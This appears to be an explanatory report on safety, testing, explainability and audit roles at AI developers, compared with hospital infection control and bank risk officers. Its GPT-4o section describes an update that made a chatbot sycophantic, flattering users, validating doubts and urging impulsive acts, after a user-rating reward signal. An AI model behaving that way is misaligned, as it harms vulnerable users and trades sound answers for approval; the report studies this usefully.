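# Safety, Explainability and Assurance Roles Inside AI Developers

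## Who does what: testing, safety, explainability and assurance roles

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ staff to check their colleagues' work. These staff test the systems, look for ways they could hurt someone, try to explain the systems' behaviour, and make sure the company follows its own rules. Their titles include evaluation engineer, red teamer, responsible AI lead and risk officer. Some can hold back a product, while others can only advise. Hospitals, banks, space agencies and aircraft makers have employed people in similar roles for decades. For those older industries, researchers can partly answer whether such staff make products safer or mainly make a company look careful, but they have barely begun to answer that question for AI.

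### From training to the boardroom

Suppose a company wants to update the model behind its popular chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the early steps of such a release in unusual detail.

The developers are the only group described here who can repair the model directly. They start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developers want to know whether a change makes the model better at what the company wants. If it does not, they can drop the change or train again.

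Testers do quality assurance (QA), which means checking whether a product meets its stated requirements. At OpenAI in 2025, this meant running each candidate model through fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and studying their ratings and habits. Testers report faults to the developers with evidence, but someone else usually decides whether to delay the release until the faults are fixed.

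A safety team has a wider brief, which is to find and reduce the harm a product could do, even when it works as specified. Its members may attack their own company's model to see what it will help a criminal do (red teaming), or check how it answers someone who writes about suicide. Some safety teams have stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a release. In the spring of 2025, some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. Its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception were used more to track progress.

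Specialists in explainability and interpretability study why a model answered as it did, which test scores don't show. Explainability is how well a system's outputs can be explained to the people who need an explanation, such as a user, a rejected loan applicant, an auditor or a developer. Interpretability is research that tries to understand a model from its internal workings. If these specialists find that a loan-scoring model relies heavily on postcodes, for example, they can tell the developers what to change and the safety team what to test. However, a launch doesn't necessarily depend on their findings. OpenAI's 2025 list of pre-release checks had four entries (problem sets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests), none of which was an explanation of how the model works.

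Staff in the risk function, often under a chief risk officer, judge whether a release would push the company's total risk above the level the board has accepted. They can challenge the executive who wants to launch. If that fails, they can go to the chief executive or, in companies that allow it, to the board.

Internal audit examines how well all these people manage risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes a loose sense of the term, which covers any audit by a company's own staff, from a strict one. In the strict sense, internal audit is a function separate from senior management that evaluates the company's risk management and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. Such an auditor would normally check whether the safety team ran the tests that company policy requires, whether anyone overruled the team, and whether the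 policy is any good, rather than test the chatbot herself. She cannot order a repair, because she would then have to audit her own decision, so she reports problems to the board.

The board of directors has to decide whether the company is running risks that it can defend to shareholders and other stakeholders. It has the strongest remedies, since it can change the company's risk limits or replace its chief executive, but it sees the least of what happens inside the company. *The Three Lines Model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, notes that board members often meet only a few times a year and have other jobs. They can ask management how things stand, but they also need to hear it from someone who does not run the business.

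### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates the difference between QA, safety and assurance. The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of a sound answer. The new model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Yet its results on the problem sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No check in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on the related subject of emotional reliance. The company completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse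 it on 28 April.

OpenAI says a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a harsher account, in which the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that the model was too sycophantic and managers approved it anyway because users came back more often. In both accounts, managers launched the model on the basis of its metrics despite doubts based on expert judgement.

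It is hard to say how much harm this one update did. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, traces the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. The trouble therefore began before the April update, and according to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had a sycophancy problem.

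From a QA tester's perspective, the update had only one gap. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but no test covered that requirement. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use and its users' needs. A model can do well on verification and badly on validation. IEEE (2025), the international engineering association, publishes the current standard for both.

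A safety specialist can begin without a written requirement, by asking what happens to an unhappy person who talks for hours to a chatbot that agrees with him. Assurance gives someone other than the builder justified confidence that a system or a company's controls meet stated requirements. An auditor who compared the Model Spec with the list of tests could have found the gap without using the chatbot, and could have told the board. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test results are good.

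### The three lines model

Many companies divide these duties according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020 as a revision of its older "three lines of defence". The first line makes and delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line, which typically includes compliance, security and quality assurance, provides expertise to the first line, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about how well everyone else manages risk. The board oversees all three lines, and outside auditors or regulators may provide further assurance.

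The lines are roles and need not match the units on an organisation chart. A safety team does first-line work when it designs a model's safeguards and second-line work when it judges whether they are good enough. This overlap matters because the IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line. Their advice contributes to managers' decisions, and some also set limits and write policy, which the IIA treats as taking part in management's work.

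### Three kinds of independence

Independence is a checker's freedom from the people whose work they check. IEEE standard 1012 divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA uses the same division for its software, and its *IV&V Surveillance* reproduces the definitions (IV&V is independent verification and validation).

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in developing the system and who form their own understanding of the problem. Their fresh view helps them notice subtle errors that the developers overlook. Managerial independence requires that the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and can report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence requires that someone outside the development organisation controls the checking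 budget, so that nobody can stop an unwelcome inquiry by diverting its funding.

A team can have one kind of independence and lack another. For example, a red team whose members never worked on the model's training would be technically independent. But it would lack managerial and financial independence if its head reported to the head of product and its computing time came out of the product budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes a real case. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and so was free of the Shuttle programme's managers, but part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle programme. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, argues that outside evaluators are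 not truly independent when a company commissions them, because the company chooses the assessment and controls its terms. Engineers combine the three kinds of independence in different degrees, from a wholly separate contractor to a colleague on the same team.

### Central and embedded teams

A company also has to decide whether to put its specialists in a central team with its own management or embed them in product or research groups, under the managers of those groups.

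Deciding how closely checkers should work with developers is partly a trade-off between speed and independence. US Air Force representatives told the National Academies' committee that findings took longer to reach the developers when the checkers were further from the daily work. Embedded checkers attend the same reviews as the developers and can object immediately. But the committee thought they were barely independent, because they answer to the same managers, feel pressure from their peers and may unconsciously approve a bad group decision.

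AI companies often call this work responsible AI, an umbrella term for fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and safety. The central teams responsible for it vary widely in power. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central governance teams at technology and consulting firms that decide which AI ideas the company should pursue. The central teams in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), which draws on an assessment of several semi-independent business units, mostly offered optional toolkits, templates and training. Staff were more likely to use these resources when they were built into software they already worked in. This finding concerns tools rather than where staff sit in the organization, but it fits the recommendation in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that companies build this work into their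 ordinary product delivery process. Neither the finding nor the recommendation removes the drawback that the National Academies' committee identified, and a company could reasonably want both embedded staff to catch problems early and a central team that can say no.

### How to tell whether a role works

Three kinds of outcome can serve as evidence. The first is activity, meaning the tests staff run, the reviews they hold and the reports they write. Activity is easy to count but proves little, since the GPT-4o update went through problem sets, safety evaluations, expert sessions and an A/B test before release.

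Decisions are the releases that a company changed, delayed or stopped because of what its staff found. They are better evidence, but a low number is ambiguous. A team that never blocks a release may be powerless, or it may have persuaded the developers to fix everything before the launch meeting. A team may also make a difference just by existing. The Air Force believed that having a capable checking team gave developers a strong reason to work carefully, and a count of decisions would miss that effect.

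Harm means incidents, injuries, financial losses and deaths. A role works if it reduces harm, even if its holders attend few meetings. Harm is the outcome researchers can most easily misread, because of how companies come to have safety staff and how incidents become known.

#### Careful firms hire safety staff

A careful company hires safety staff, but it also trains its workers, maintains its equipment and gives its projects enough time. It will therefore have fewer accidents than a careless company even if its safety staff achieve nothing, and anyone who simply compares the two will wrongly credit the staff with the difference. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

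OHSAS 18001 is a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Three years after certification, the risk of a severe accident was 15% lower in the certified group, but it had already been 14% lower two years before certification. Certification itself seems to have added almost nothing, unless the workplaces made their improvements early, while preparing for it.

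Results from the United States are more favourable. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used certification data from 1995 to 2016 and found the same selection effect, with the standard attracting workplaces that were already safer. They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how much each group's record changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. They estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%. The two studies differ in country, period and the accidents they counted, so neither refutes the other. Both rightly compare the change in companies that adopted a safety measure with the change in similar companies that did not.

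Comparing a company's record before and after it hires a safety team can mislead, because the company may have hired the team just after a terrible year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Random assignment would remove this problem, but Schuett (2022) observes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that researchers cannot feasibly run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves. He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although three quarters of the internal auditors who answered a 2015 survey across 166 countries said their organisations followed it.

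#### Good teams find more incidents

A good safety team also changes the number of incidents a firm records, because finding incidents is part of its job. Two firms of the same size with the same product could therefore record different numbers if one has a better safety team.

| | Firm with a good team | Firm with a weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 60 |
| Incidents that staff found and reported | 40 | 10 |
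| Share found | 80% | 17% |

Someone who sees only the reports will think the firm with the good team is four times as dangerous, even though it had ten fewer incidents. The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff find, so it can rise because the product got worse or because staff looked harder. Likewise, if the firm with the weak team hired better people and came to resemble the other, its incidents would fall by a sixth while its reports quadrupled.

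Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, met this problem in the 1990s while studying medication errors in eight hospital units. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, the units' managers ranged from punitive to open. Edmondson expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer recorded errors, but they had more. The pattern grew slightly stronger when she adjusted for how ill the patients were. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey results nor the error counts, then spent a couple of days in each unit and rated how willingly the staff talked about mistakes. His ratings supported the explanation that the better units were hiding fewer errors, though eight units is a small sample.

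Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed incident reports from 148 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. Staff filed 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone, as use of the reporting system spread. In the 2011 data, the researchers found no relation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said that their trust encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat lower where they said that it punished the people involved (−0.18). The hospital regulator was using reporting rates in its assessments at the time, and Howell and colleagues advised against judging a hospital's safety by them.

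Incident counts are more reliable evidence when nobody can overlook the harm, such as a death or a crash, or when someone outside the team does the counting. Much of the harm a chatbot might do meets neither condition. For example, OpenAI's leaders heard about some troubled users in March 2025 because those users happened to write to them.

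## Infection control staff in American hospitals

Patients sometimes catch infections in hospital, for instance through a surgical wound, a urinary catheter or a ventilator. Doctors call these nosocomial infections, and hospitals employ nurses and physicians to prevent them. In the 1970s the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US federal public health agency, began studying whether these staff reduced infections. Its researchers counted infections using patients' medical records rather than incident reports, so a hospital was less likely to look dangerous merely because its staff reported more.

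### How the job began

Outbreaks of penicillin-resistant staphylococcus in the 1950s, especially in hospital nurseries, led some hospitals to track infections. Dixon, in *Control of Health-Care–Associated Infections, 1961–2011*, describes how the work became a profession. The pioneers were mostly in large academic hospitals, but most Americans got their hospital care elsewhere, so from 1965 CDC developed its methods in eight community hospitals. Other hospitals then retrained their own nurses and laboratory workers as infection control practitioners, many through a week-long course at CDC. Physicians supervised them part time, often without pay.

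The practitioners counted infections, looked for patterns, investigated outbreaks and taught their colleagues how to prevent them. They could reduce harm only by changing what other people did at the bedside, and CDC's researchers planned their study around that idea. Haley's *The usefulness of a conceptual model* (1981) reports that the researchers' interviews revealed substantial gaps between recommended and actual patient care, and that hospitals differed widely in how they tried to close them.

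By the mid-1970s some hospitals still had no infection control programme. Nobody could require one with much confidence because, as Dixon admits, the evidence that programmes worked was mostly anecdotal.

### The SENIC project

CDC responded with the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC). Its researchers drew a random sample of 338 US general hospitals, stratified by region, number of beds and teaching status to make it nationally representative. About half had established infection programmes. A 1976 survey of all US hospitals recorded what each programme consisted of.

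The researchers measured infections by retrospective chart review, reading patients' records after the event for signs of the four main types: urinary tract infections, surgical wound infections, pneumonia and bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). In total, they reviewed more than 339,000 records of patients treated in 1970 or 1975–76, about 1,000 per hospital.

With data from two dates, the researchers could compare each hospital with its own past. This removes part of the selection effect, because a hospital that had always been careful would also have had a low rate in 1970. They also adjusted for other characteristics of the hospitals and their patients, because a hospital that treats sicker people will have more infections however good its staff are.

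Chart review can find only what someone wrote down. If an infection control nurse persuades doctors to order more tests and keep better notes, reviewers will find more infections in her hospital, and her programme will look worse than it is. The team studied this problem separately before the main results appeared, in Haley, Hooton and colleagues (1980), *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy of retrospective chart review*. They also checked the method's accuracy in pilot hospitals.

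Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, reported the main results. Hospitals with the most effective programmes cut their infection rates by 32%. In hospitals without effective programmes, the overall rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. The effective programmes had four things in common:

- organised surveillance (systematic counting of infections) and organised control activities
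- a physician trained in infection control who was effective in the role
- one infection control nurse for every 250 beds
- a system for reporting infection rates back to practising surgeons

The right mix of measures depended on the type of infection. Reporting infection rates to surgeons, for example, mattered for surgical wound infections. According to CDC's *Public Health Focus* (1992), only 0.2% of US hospitals had programmes that were effective against all four types of infection.

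Haley and colleagues estimated that hospitals were preventing only 6% of the roughly 2 million hospital-acquired infections a year, or about 120,000. Hospitals could have prevented 32%, or about 640,000, if all of them had adopted the most effective kind of programme.

### What a programme cost

CDC put the cost of an infection control programme at $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, and at $243 million for all US hospitals. It put the cost of the infections themselves at about $4 billion. Dividing the first total by the second gives the break-even point:

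$243 million ÷ $4,000 million ≈ 6%

Hospitals would recover the cost of their programmes by preventing about 6% of infections, which happens to be the share they were preventing in the mid-1970s. On the same figures, infections cost about $1 million for every 250 beds, so a $60,000 programme that prevented 32% of them would avoid around $320,000 of that cost.

The calculation overstates the savings by assuming that a hospital saves the full average cost of each infection it avoids, when it still has to pay for wards and staff if patients go home earlier. But the margin is wide enough that even a fairly large error would not change the conclusion. By the time CDC published the figures, hospitals also had a stronger reason to prevent infections, because the government's new prospective payment system paid them a price set in advance for each case, so they bore nearly the whole cost of an infection.

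### What hospitals did next

*Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (Haley, Morgan and colleagues, 1985) compared the 1976 survey with a 1983 survey of a random sample of hospitals.

| | 1976 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with one infection control nurse per 250 beds | 22% | 57% |
| Hospitals that tracked surgical wound infections | 90% | 79% |
| Hospitals that reported each surgeon's infection rate to the surgeon | 19% | 13% |
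| Estimated share of infections prevented nationally | 6% | 9% |

Hospitals had hired many more nurses but did less of the work that SENIC had linked to safer surgery. Only 15% had a physician with training in infection control. More hospitals now had programmes of the kind that prevented urinary infections, pneumonia and bacteraemia, but the number with the kind that prevented surgical wound infections had not risen.

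The 9% is an estimate of what the programmes of 1983 should achieve. The researchers based it on the survey of programmes and in effect took the SENIC results as given. They did not count infections again, so the table doesn't quite prove that nurses achieve little without the other components.

Accreditation may explain some of the hiring. In 1976 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began to require an infection control programme. Dixon credits SENIC's findings for this rule, but the dates do not fit well, since the researchers were still reviewing 1975–76 records and did not publish their main results until 1985. A hospital could also have the required programme without the components that made programmes work.

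Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, requires participating hospitals to have an "active" infection programme. The *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (Talbot, Baliga and colleagues, 2025), a statement by four professional societies, objects that the word still has no clear definition. A hospital could meet the requirement with a committee that reviews policies and files the required infection reports. So could a hospital that also audits practice on the wards, looks for patterns in every infection and sets targets for all its staff, although the second programme would probably prevent more infections.

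### How far to trust the result

SENIC was observational, and comparing changes over time doesn't fully remove the selection effect. A hospital that hired a trained physician and an extra nurse in 1973 may also have bought better equipment or appointed a stricter head of surgery that year. Haley and colleagues describe the programmes as "strongly associated" with lower infection rates, and then say that programmes with the right components "reduced" them. The second claim is stronger and depends on how well the adjustments worked.

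Some of the 18% rise may reflect better detection. The same team published a companion paper on how hospitals recognised more infections between 1970 and 1976 because they used more diagnostic tests, according to the list of papers in UT Southwestern's *Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC Project)*. If testing grew equally in both groups of hospitals, the gap between them would still be meaningful. If testing grew faster in hospitals with programmes, SENIC understated the benefit.

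The study also tested the components together. Hospitals with all of them did much better, but the results don't show precisely how much a nurse would achieve alone, or what would happen if a hospital kept the surgeons' reports and dropped the physician. Nonetheless, one nurse per 250 beds has long served as a staffing rule.

The data are also 50 years old. According to a teaching note from the University of Pittsburgh, hospital practice has changed substantially since then, and pneumonia and bacteraemia now make up a much larger share of hospital infections. The 32% is best read as evidence that a well-designed programme can prevent a large share of infections. It is much less useful as a forecast for a modern hospital.

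### Later staffing studies

SENIC would be hard to repeat in the United States. By the early 1990s virtually every hospital had an infection control programme, so researchers had almost no hospitals without one to use for comparison. Most later studies instead test whether hospitals with more infection control staff have fewer infections.

Clifford, Newhart and colleagues (2022), in *Infection preventionist staffing levels and rates of 10 types of healthcare-associated infections*, followed one 528-bed teaching hospital from 2012 to 2021. Its full-time posts for infection preventionists, the current name for infection control practitioners, ranged from two to eight. Eight of the ten types of infection peaked when the hospital had the fewest and least experienced infection staff. But bloodstream infections from central lines, the long catheters that deliver drugs into large veins, rose when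 ordinary nursing hours fell, even though the hospital had a preventionist and a specialist physician at the time. Infection staff apparently could not make up for a shortage of bedside nurses. Because the study covers only one hospital, it is also hard to separate the effect of staffing from other changes over those years.

Comparisons across hospitals give mixed results on whether better infection control staffing goes with lower infection rates. A favourable one came from APIC, the infection preventionists' professional association, which had built an online calculator to recommend staffing levels. In APIC's *Hospitals that are Understaffed for Infection Prevention and Control Have Higher Rates* (2024), 79.2% of 390 hospitals had fewer infection control staff than the calculator recommended. Of these understaffed hospitals, 25% had high rates of catheter-associated urinary tract infection,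 compared with 7% of the others.

The study is not strong enough to support the claim by APIC's president that it "lays to rest any doubt" about the need for adequate staffing. The association has an interest in the answer, and the study compared hospitals at one point in time. *Understaffed hospitals have higher rates of infection*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, notes that about nine in ten hospitals with more than 100 beds were understaffed, while more than half of the smaller ones had more staff than recommended. Part of the difference in infection rates could therefore be due to hospital size, since large and small hospitals treat different patients.

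Malheiro, Gomes and colleagues (2024) found mixed results in *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence*, which used a May 2023 survey of 18,261 patients in 119 Portuguese hospitals. On medical wards, hospitals with the most infection control nurses per bed had fewer catheter-associated urinary infections than those with the fewest. In surgical departments, however, hospitals with more infection control staff had more wound infections. The researchers do not conclude that the staff caused these infections. More staff may find more infections, or a hospital may have hired them because its infection rate was already high. The researchers also cite evidence that surveillance tends to raise recorded rates at first and lower them after about five years, which a one-time survey would miss.

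Before-and-after accounts are more dramatic but less reliable. Carilion Clinic, a group of eight American hospitals, increased its number of infection preventionists from 11 in August 2020 to 24 in 2023. CMM's *Infection Rates Plummeted When Hospital Hired More Infection Preventionists*, a trade press report, describes a marked fall in several infections. But Carilion began hiring at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, when infection rates had risen across American hospitals, so its rates might well have fallen as the pandemic eased even without the new staff.

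*Core components for effective infection prevention and control programmes* (Storr, Twyman and colleagues, 2017) sets out the World Health Organization's advice that every acute hospital should have a dedicated, trained infection team. The expert panel rated the recommendation "strong" but the evidence "very low quality". It kept one preventionist per 250 beds as the minimum but suggested one per 100, because patients are sicker and the job has grown. American hospitals already come close to the suggested ratio, with an average of one preventionist per 103 beds in a 2025 APIC survey (Reese and Crapanzano-Sigafoos, 2026).

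The evidence is better for some of the practices that infection staff promote. Dixon describes two projects, published in 2005 and 2006, in which many intensive care units adopted fairly simple precautions for central lines. Bloodstream infections fell by roughly 65% in both projects. The units' own staff carried out the precautions, which fits the idea behind SENIC that specialists do the most good by changing their colleagues' routines.

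### Why the effect was measurable

Hospital infections suit this kind of research because they are frequent. If one patient in twenty catches an infection, reviewers who read 1,000 charts from one hospital would expect to find 50 infections, and a programme that cut the rate by 32% would leave 34. Chance moves a count of 50 by about seven in either direction, so one hospital would be weak evidence, but across hundreds of hospitals most of the chance variation cancels out.

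The same method fails for a rare disaster. If each hospital suffered one every 20 years, and half of SENIC's 338 hospitals had a programme that prevented 32% of them, that half would average about six disasters a year and the other half about eight. Chance could easily hide or reverse that difference.

Infections are also easy to count, because they leave traces in patients' records and reviewers can apply the same definition to every chart. Researchers can compare infection rates across thousands of hospitals that insert the same catheters and perform the same operations, adjusting for how ill the patients were. SENIC also benefited from its timing, because it began when many hospitals had infection staff and many others did not.

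Even so, Dixon says, public health agencies rarely carry out studies like it. Such studies are expensive and can be difficult scientifically, legally and ethically, and often no company is interested enough in the answer to pay for one.

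## Risk officers and model validators in banks

Economists who study whether risk staff make banks safer often use share prices, because bank collapses are too rare to be a useful measure, unlike the hospital infections that CDC counted. A bank's shares fall sharply when investors fear large losses, and researchers can measure those falls at every listed bank every year.

A chief risk officer oversees risk across the whole bank, including the combined risk of bets made by separate departments. Banks need one partly because of how they pay people. A trader who sells insurance against a housing crash collects premiums and a bonus every year there is no crash. When a crash comes, the shareholders bear the loss, and taxpayers may share it if the government rescues the bank. Depositors have little reason to watch the trader, since the government insures their money. In the three lines model, the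 risk officer leads the second line and should restrain such bets, but she can do so only if the people making them have to listen to her.

### How the Risk Management Index works

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure that power in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance, 2013). They suspected that some banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy regulators, while the trading desks stay in charge. They used the public filings of 72 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. For each company, in each year from 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things.

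| Component | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|
| Existence | Whether one official was responsible for risk across the whole company |
| Rank | Whether that official was an executive officer |
| Top-five pay | Whether the official was among the five best-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The official's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay |
| Committee experience | Whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance |
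| Committee activity | Whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies that year |

Pay is included as a sign of power, on the assumption that a bank pays most to the people it listens to. The company had a chief risk officer or equivalent in 81% of the annual records, but that person was an executive in only 40% of the records and one of the five best paid in only 21%.

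The researchers combined the six components with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures how the components vary together, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves. But the method gives the most weight to components that tend to go together, which are not necessarily the ones that reduce risk most.

Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned just less than the fifth. If a company had no risk officer, they generally used the finance chief's pay instead. This makes such companies look better on relative pay, which should make an effect harder to find. Their results became stronger when they set relative pay to zero for those companies.

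In 1994 only 40% of the companies had a risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, and the average index score had risen from 0.48 to 0.64. Just before the financial crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, while Citigroup, which needed a government rescue in 2008, scored 0.48. But the index was an imperfect guide. Wachovia scored 0.83, well above the average, and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

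### What the index predicted

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger is tail risk, the size of a bank's losses on its worst days:

tail risk = −(average return on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in the year)

A year has about 250 trading days, so this covers the worst 12 or 13. The average in the sample was 0.047, so a typical bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day.

The table gives the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the index. Over the whole period that is about 0.28 points, somewhat less than half the gap between Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase.

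| Period | Outcome | Difference, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | Tail risk | 10.6% lower |
| 2007–08 | Return on assets | 89% higher |
| 1995–2010 | Tail risk, comparing different banks | 5.4% lower |
| 1995–2010 | Tail risk, comparing each bank with itself in other years | 13.2% lower |
| 1995–2010 | Return on assets | 15.8% higher |

The effect on tail risk is modest. Over the longer period, it would reduce the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. The 89% looks large mainly because profits had shrunk so much in the crisis that a small difference made a large percentage. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the crisis figures, because a two-year comparison cannot control for lasting differences between banks that they did not measure.

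Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. They seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities, the investments at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the largest banks holding disproportionately many of them. It is therefore unclear which risks the strong risk officers persuaded their banks to avoid.

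In 2007 and 2008, banks with high scores had clearly lower tail risk, even before adjustment for other differences between banks. Over the whole period, the unadjusted link was weak. The correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was only −0.03, and average tail risk was 0.040 for banks that scored above the median and 0.044 for the others. Large banks tend to have both stronger risk staff and greater tail risk, so a simple comparison may hide part of the benefit. The longer-run finding therefore depends heavily on the adjustments for size and other characteristics.

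### Do cautious banks simply choose strong risk officers?

The selection effect is a serious problem here too, since a cautious bank may take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. The bias could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had lower index scores than other banks over the following decade and improved no faster. If banks chose their risk staff to match their risks, those with the worst losses in 1998 should have strengthened their controls the most afterwards. The finding suggests instead that banks have lasting habits, cautious or aggressive, that shape both their risks and their risk staff.

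The researchers therefore obtained the 13.2% figure by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any habit that stays constant. But a bank's habits can change. If a new chief executive sold the riskiest investments and promoted the risk officer in the same year, the bank's tail risk would fall as its index score rose, even though the promotion had caused none of the improvement.

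To deal with this, they used an instrumental variable, which changes the strength of a bank's risk staff but affects its risk in no other way. Their instrument was the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A bank whose peers had strengthened their risk staff tended to have stronger risk staff itself, and its peers' decisions should depend little on its own appetite for risk. The results held up, and a further model that took account of each bank's tail risk in the previous two years gave a result in the same direction.

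The weak point is the assumption about peers, because banks of similar size often share regulators and lines of business and so may become more cautious together. Ellul and Yerramilli answer that the 1998 crisis began in Russia and the later one in American housing, so similar investments are unlikely to explain both. They conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot be the whole explanation, and admit it is very difficult to separate the two possible causes.

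Their *Internet Appendix* (2012) gives another reason for caution. It rebuilds the index in two ways, one with the same weights in every year and the other with a seventh component for whether the main management risk committee reported to the board. Both versions still predicted lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, but neither did so reliably when each bank was compared with itself over time, the test that best accounts for banks' lasting habits. The original index passed that test for tail risk and two other measures of risk. There is good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers were safer, but weaker evidence that the officers made them safer.

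It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee separately, the committee's quality accounted for most of the lower tail risk and the healthier loans during the crisis. Over the longer period, only the officer's pay predicted lower tail risk, and neither measure did when they compared each bank with itself over time.

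### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to argue with her own boss, who may care most about growth. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether this reporting line matters. They related shareholders' returns at 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008 to how each bank was organised in 2006.

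Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference. But data on reporting lines were available for 85 mostly larger banks, whose shareholders lost 26% on average. After adjustments, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

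These differences are implausibly large, and they rest on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the result. Aebi and colleagues also found no valid instrument to correct for selection, so boards that already worried about risk may have chosen to hear from their risk officers directly.

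They also found that a bank with a risk committee had returns about 31 points lower than a bank without one, but each meeting in the year added about 5 points back, so a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before the bank did better than one with no committee. Banks with more former bankers on their boards did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some of the models, which casts some doubt on Ellul and Yerramilli's decision to count a committee's financial experience as a strength.

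Both studies suggest that the benefits of strong risk staff are easy to overlook in good years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high scores had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may lower a bank's returns in normal times, and that she may struggle to explain to shareholders why rivals are earning more.

### When the law required the post

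The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, allowed a stronger test. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Some banks therefore created these roles because the law required them to.

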